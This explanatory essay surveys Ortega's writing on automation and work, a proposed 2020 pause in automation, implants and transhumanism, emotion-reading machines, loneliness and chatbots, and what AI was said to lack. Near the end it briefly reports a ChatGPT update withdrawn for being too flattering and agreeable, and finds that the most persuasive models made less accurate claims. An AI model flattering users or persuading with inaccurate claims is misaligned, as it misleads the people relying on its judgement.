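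Otero-Iglesias would rather share out the work. He notes that the Dutch worked about 30 hours a week and the Germans 35, while Greeks, Portuguese and Spaniards worked more than the European average. Mercader Uguina objects that plans to share work often assume the number of jobs is fixed, an error economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy. If it were fixed, a government could end unemployment just by shortening the week. The objection applies only partly to Otero-Iglesias's proposal, because he says that shorter hours need a highly skilled workforce. The Dutch can work less because they produce more in an hour, so their short week may be more a result of prosperity than a cause of it. In September 2025 the Spanish Congress rejected a bill to cut the legal week from 40 hours to 37.5.

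Otero-Iglesias mentions a wage supplement as a compromise. The state would top up low earnings, though he expects this to need many inspections to prevent fraud. An economist at Pompeu Fabra University developed a similar idea in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026). He would guarantee a decent income to everyone who works or cannot work, and only subsistence to those who prefer not to work. For workers he suggests a negative income tax, which pays people who earn below a set level instead of taxing them. He wants to keep some link between what people receive from society and what they contribute.

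Mercader Uguina also describes a way to pay people without defining a robot or raising wage taxes. Alaska puts at least a quarter of its oil and mineral revenue into a public fund and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was 1,884 dollars in 2014. A state that held shares in automated companies could pay a similar dividend. But it would have to buy the shares first, whereas Alaska already owned the oil.

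### The 2020 pause

In July 2020, four years after the book, Ortega made his most unusual proposal, a temporary halt to some automation. He made it with Federico Steinberg, an economist at the Elcano Royal Institute, in *Por una pausa temporal vinculada al COVID-19 en la automatización* (Ortega and Steinberg, 2020). They argued that the pandemic gave companies reasons to automate, because machines do not fall ill and customers were avoiding contact with staff. Unemployment was already rising, and they feared that companies would use the pandemic to replace people, who would then have no jobs to return to, and that populists would benefit.

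The pause would last about two years, until the economy had regained its earlier level. It would apply only to technology that replaces workers, so companies could still introduce technology that helped people work better or did what no human could. Governments, employers and unions would agree to it voluntarily in each country. Internationally, Ortega and Steinberg proposed working through the International Labour Organization, which brings together the same three parties, with support from the G20 and the World Trade Organization.

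Workers would use the two years to retrain, and governments would pay for this from their recovery funds, which in Spain came largely from the European Union. Ortega and Steinberg cite a World Economic Forum estimate that 54% of workers would need new skills by 2022. They add that everyone would have to study for 101 days a year, nearly half of all working days. The Forum's figure was 101 days over the whole period, so the plan is much more practical than they made it sound.

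They also had poorer countries in mind. Rich countries wanted to bring factories home for security, and producing at home is most profitable when robots do most of the work. The poorer country then loses its factory, and the richer one gains few jobs. If companies could not automate, they would have less reason to move production home.

The plan depends on telling replacement from assistance, and Ortega and Steinberg admit that this is not always possible. They name banking as one sector where technology replaces people. Suppose a bank launches an app for making transfers from home, and counter work at its branches falls by half. Whether the app replaces the counter staff or frees them for better work depends on whether the bank dismisses them or trains them to advise on mortgages, which nobody could tell by examining the app.

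A workable pause would therefore have to restrict dismissals instead of technologies. Spain did this in March 2020, when the government stopped employers from using the pandemic to justify dismissals. It also paid much of the wages of furloughed workers, who numbered more than three million that spring. Neither measure required officials to classify software. Spanish judges had also begun to intervene. *Robotización/automatización y despido objetivo por causas técnicas (Art. 52 c ET)* (Jurado Segovia, 2020) discusses a Las Palmas court ruling that a dismissal linked to automation was unfair. In Spain an unfair dismissal normally entitles the worker to 33 days' pay per year of service instead of 20, unless the company takes the worker back. If other courts had followed, the extra compensation would have been something like a robot tax paid to the replaced worker.

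The pause would also have been hard to enforce. A bank that kept its promise while its competitors automated would have had higher costs, and a voluntary agreement would have had no penalty for leaving. International labour agreements take years to negotiate, so this one might not have been ready until after the pause was due to end.

No country adopted the proposal, and the outcome was better than Ortega and Steinberg had feared. Factories around the world installed a record number of robots in 2021, yet by the end of that year more people were in work in Spain than before the pandemic. Banks did behave as the two expected, closing roughly a quarter of their Spanish branches between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, although mergers and low interest rates contributed. The retraining went ahead without the pause, as Spain assigned about 3.6 billion euros of European recovery money to digital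 skills.

Nobody seems to have answered Ortega and Steinberg in print. *La pandemia de COVID-19 resucita el miedo a la robotización* (Estévez Sanz, 2020), published two months later, comes closest to an opposing view, arguing that failing to robotise may be worse in the long run. Otero-Iglesias had written in 2017 that questioning progress and trying to steer it is important, but that stopping it usually brings enormous suffering. Ortega and Steinberg could have accepted that, since they insisted they were not suspending technical progress.

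Ortega had called the march of the robots unstoppable. A two-year pause is consistent with that if the march is unstoppable because knowledge accumulates and nobody can unlearn it. It is inconsistent if the reason is competition, because a voluntary agreement leaves the competition in place. The economist in Ara takes the second view. He would like to slow AI down but considers it impossible, since a Catalan exporter must cut costs when a Chinese or American competitor does.

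His alternative is to reserve some tasks for people, an idea he takes from Gates, but only in services that do not compete internationally. Care for the elderly would easily qualify. Bank branches are a less certain case, because their customers live nearby but can open an account with a foreign bank on their phones.

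## People and machines: identity, feelings and implants

### Complement or accessory

Robots also affect people who keep their jobs. According to the review in Nueva Revista, Ortega feared that people might become mere accessories of the machinery, lose some of their abilities and think less critically. Taken to an extreme, the logic of computation could make them dispensable. He wanted machines to complement people instead, helping them do their own work better. In 2016 he thought the choice was already urgent and was ours to make.

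The difference between a complement and an accessory is mostly who decides what to do. A surgeon who operates with the Da Vinci system, one of the medical robots in Fundación Telefónica's exhibition guide, directs the instruments to carry out her own plan. A warehouse worker with a headset follows the software's instructions on where to go.

Otamendi Fudio connects the fear with the American economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote of powerful data collection replacing human theoretical intuition. A doctor who used to reason from symptoms to a cause might end up reading out a score. A 2025 study provides some evidence of such a loss. At four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before the clinics introduced an AI detection system, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients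 or workload may explain part of the drop.

An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils is more informative because it compared two ways of using the same AI model. For maths practice, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave some pupils an ordinary chatbot and others a tutor version that withheld answers and gave hints prepared with teachers. A third group had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than the books group, while the tutor group did about as well as the books group. Good design therefore prevented the loss of skill, as Ortega hoped it could, but the pupils learned no more than they would have from a book.

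### The new social contract

Ortega's remedy went well beyond better design. He proposed a new social contract in which people and machines cooperate, in Otamendi Fudio's words, "to the point that technology integrates us". This could mean that technology becomes part of people, which is how Otero-Iglesias understood the book when he wrote about cyborgs. Read literally, it means that people become part of the technology, which is close to what Ortega wanted to avoid. Otamendi Fudio understandably found the idea transhumanist and divisive.

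Ortega was clearer in 2019, when he told Palacios that people would have to integrate robots into themselves if they did not want robots to surpass them in many things. He said transhumanism had already begun and would bring genetic modification as well as implants, though society was still some way from that. He was more reserved about immortality, saying that Silicon Valley was "obsessed" with it and that immortal people would be another species, perhaps with no reason to have children.

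Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher at the University of Málaga, told Telos (2025) that transhumanism is a dystopia, though a useful one because it points to problems people will have to face. He explained that transhumanists consider enhancing human beings necessary and even a moral obligation. Ortega's 2019 argument that people must either merge with machines or fall behind comes close to this view.

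Transhumanists may themselves be partly responsible for that choice. Fundación Telefónica's guide describes a 2016 proposal from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee to restrict human enhancement. The guide's explanation is that, without limits, enhanced human-machine hybrids would force the rest of humanity to improve or disappear.

It is also doubtful that merging would stop machines from surpassing people. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The pairs tended to gain where the person was better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. A faster connection between brain and machine would not give the weaker partner anything more to contribute. (These people used screens, however, and an implant that improved someone's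 memory might have a different effect.)

Implants also raise the question of who controls them. More than 350 blind people received the Argus II, a retinal implant made by the Californian company Second Sight. When the company ran into financial trouble, it stopped supporting the device, and patients whose implants failed had almost nowhere to get them repaired. Someone whose eyesight depends on a company's finances is uncomfortably close to being an accessory. Merging with machines answers Ortega's fear only if people can switch the device off, get it repaired and change supplier, all of which are harder with an implant than with a phone.

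### Implants instead of phones

In the 2019 interview, Ortega described the phone in his pocket as almost an extension of his brain. He told Palacios that people would eventually carry it inside the brain, but he gave no date.

Very few people have such implants. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, reported 21 participants in its trials in January 2026, and its competitor Synchron had implanted its device in about ten people. A review of earlier trials counted fewer than 70 people since 1998 whose implants let them control a computer or another device. Nearly all the participants have paralysis from spinal injuries or diseases such as ALS, and use the implant to move a cursor, type or control a robotic arm.

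Other implants are far more common but have even less to do with phones. More than 150,000 people have had electrodes placed deep in the brain, mostly to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. About a million have cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve and give deaf people a sense of sound. These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury, whereas transhumanists want to add new ones.

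Neuralink's implant does not replace the phone either, because it sends brain signals wirelessly to an ordinary phone or computer, where software translates them into cursor movements. In its first user, Noland Arbaugh, most of the electrode threads slipped out of place within weeks of the operation in January 2024, and the company had to adjust the software to restore his control. Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, thought the operation well worth it, but a healthy person would be undergoing brain surgery to do something they can already do by hand.

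### Machines that read feelings

*Affective computing* is the building of machines that read and respond to emotions. According to Vanguardia's *Inteligencia Artificial con sentimientos*, it could let a phone detect from key pressure and tone of voice that its owner is nervous. The term goes back to Rosalind Picard's 1997 work. *De las emociones naturales a la emocionalidad artificial* lists "synthetic emotion" and "emotional architecture" among the term's many competitors, then proposes "artificial emotionality".

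The field covers two abilities, detecting emotions and imitating them. Fundación Telefónica's guide includes robots that do both. Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal designed at MIT in the 1990s, recognised emotions and simulated its own by moving its ears, eyes and mouth. Pepper, a wheeled humanoid from 2014, analysed faces and gestures and could sigh, act cheerful at kind words or act frightened when the lights went out. The first thousand Peppers sold out online in a minute in 2015, but interest faded and its owner, SoftBank, halted production in 2020.

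The Spanish roboticist Carme Torras, whom the guide quotes, would allow machines to detect emotions so that they can respond properly. She objects to displays of emotion that might convince a child or an old person that the machine cares and that other people are no longer necessary. By contrast, European law has since February 2025 banned AI that infers people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not stop a companion robot from acting affectionate.

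Wendy Moyle and colleagues in Australia tested how much of the benefit of Paro, a robotic plush seal for dementia patients, comes from its electronics. They divided 415 care-home residents with dementia into three groups. One group had the working seal, another had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the third had only the usual care. Residents talked to and looked at the working seal more than the switched-off one, but it did no better on mood or agitation.

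### Loneliness

Ortega's book linked growing loneliness, especially in the West, to the growing use of technology. This correlation does not show that technology causes loneliness, which may also be growing because people live alone more often and move further from their families. Ortega told Palacios in 2019 that his grandfather, thinking mainly of radio, had expected the new media to separate people instead of bringing them closer. Ortega thought this had partly come true and that robotics would make it worse.

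He devoted a book-length essay, the prize-winning *Soledad sin solitud* (2025), to the subject. Alonso (2026) explains in *El olvidado arte de estar a solas* that *soledad* here means loneliness people suffer against their will, while *solitud* is an old Spanish word for time alone that people seek in order to think or create. Ortega argues that screens increase *soledad* and take away *solitud*. He calls the result *tecnosoledad*, the isolation of people who are surrounded by screens and feel cut off. He also traces modern loneliness to industrialisation, migration to the cities and insecure work.

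The essay also discusses machines as companions. Ortega looks at Japan, where people can rent a pretend family or live with a robot designed to give affection, and at chatbots such as Replika. According to Alonso, he worries about the ethical and psychological consequences but does not settle whether such programs relieve isolation or only hide it. He recommends conversation between people.

In late 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a third of a British sample had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and nearly one in ten did so every week, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Cuddling up to the computer*. Replika reports more than 40 million users, though such totals usually include people who tried the app and stopped using it.

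*The AI companion who cares* found that features of the Replika app's design encourage emotional bonds. The study drew on Replika's Reddit forum, interviews with its founder and the author's own use of the app. It also describes how these bonds can break. In February 2023, for instance, Replika's company removed erotic role-play, and many users grieved as if a partner had changed overnight.

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the largest controlled trial on chatbots and loneliness in 2025. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. None of these conditions had a clear effect on loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, depended on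 it more and saw other people less. But the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as easily as the reverse. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues made that kind of comparison and found that a short session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Nobody has yet shown how a few years of regular use affect a person, so Ortega was right to leave the matter open.

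### Predicting wishes and free will

Ortega told Palacios that algorithms were starting to offer people desires before they were aware of them. He considered this an attack on free will, because many of these machines "know more about us than we do". At the time he was reading about surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting personal data to predict and steer what people do.

Ortega does not distinguish between predicting a wish and creating one. A waiter who guesses a regular customer's order takes away none of her freedom, but he could if he changed what she wants without her noticing. A guess made early enough might have that effect.

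There is good evidence that algorithms can shift feelings. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing people fewer posts hostile to the other party made them feel about two points warmer towards it on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had roughly the opposite effect. The effects were small, but most users never choose the order of their feed.

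Knowing the person seems to matter less for persuasion than Ortega supposed. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models and measured how far their opinions moved. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and they also tended to be less accurate. Personal data may matter more for selling products than for political argument. In politics, the danger looks more like the old one of fluent but unreliable claims, which AI models now make available to everyone at any hour.

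### What machines were said to lack

In 2019 Ortega said that machines lacked intuition and critical thinking, which he called very human attributes, and did not "yet" have emotions. He expected that AI would eventually be able to make decisions, but thought this was a long way off. He did not know whether machines would ever be conscious.

Intuition was already a risky choice in 2016, when Ortega's book came out. In March of that year, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that experts first took for a mistake. Go has far too many possible games to check every one, so strong players rely on a feeling for which moves are promising. AlphaGo had learned something that served the same purpose.

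Mathematics is a harder test, because writing a proof takes both a sense of where to look and the discipline to reject a bad step. In July 2025 a model from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. Graders marked the answers as full written proofs, so the models could not have succeeded just by trying cases until a number fitted. AI has since solved some problems that mathematicians had left open. Machines have intuition if the word means finding a promising path without checking every alternative.

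It is less clear whether AI can think critically in everyday life, which includes telling people that their question is based on a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. A model that can find the gap in a proof may still endorse a bad business plan if its training rewarded answers that users liked. The historians and philosophers who take part in AI companies' discussions are still needed.

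On emotions, the word "yet" was sensible. In 2025 researchers at the universities of Geneva and Bern gave six language models standard tests of emotional intelligence, which ask, for example, what a person in a situation feels or how best to calm them. The models averaged 81% correct, against 56% for people. These tests measure knowledge about feelings, so a model could pass them without feeling anything, and there is no accepted test of whether it does feel.
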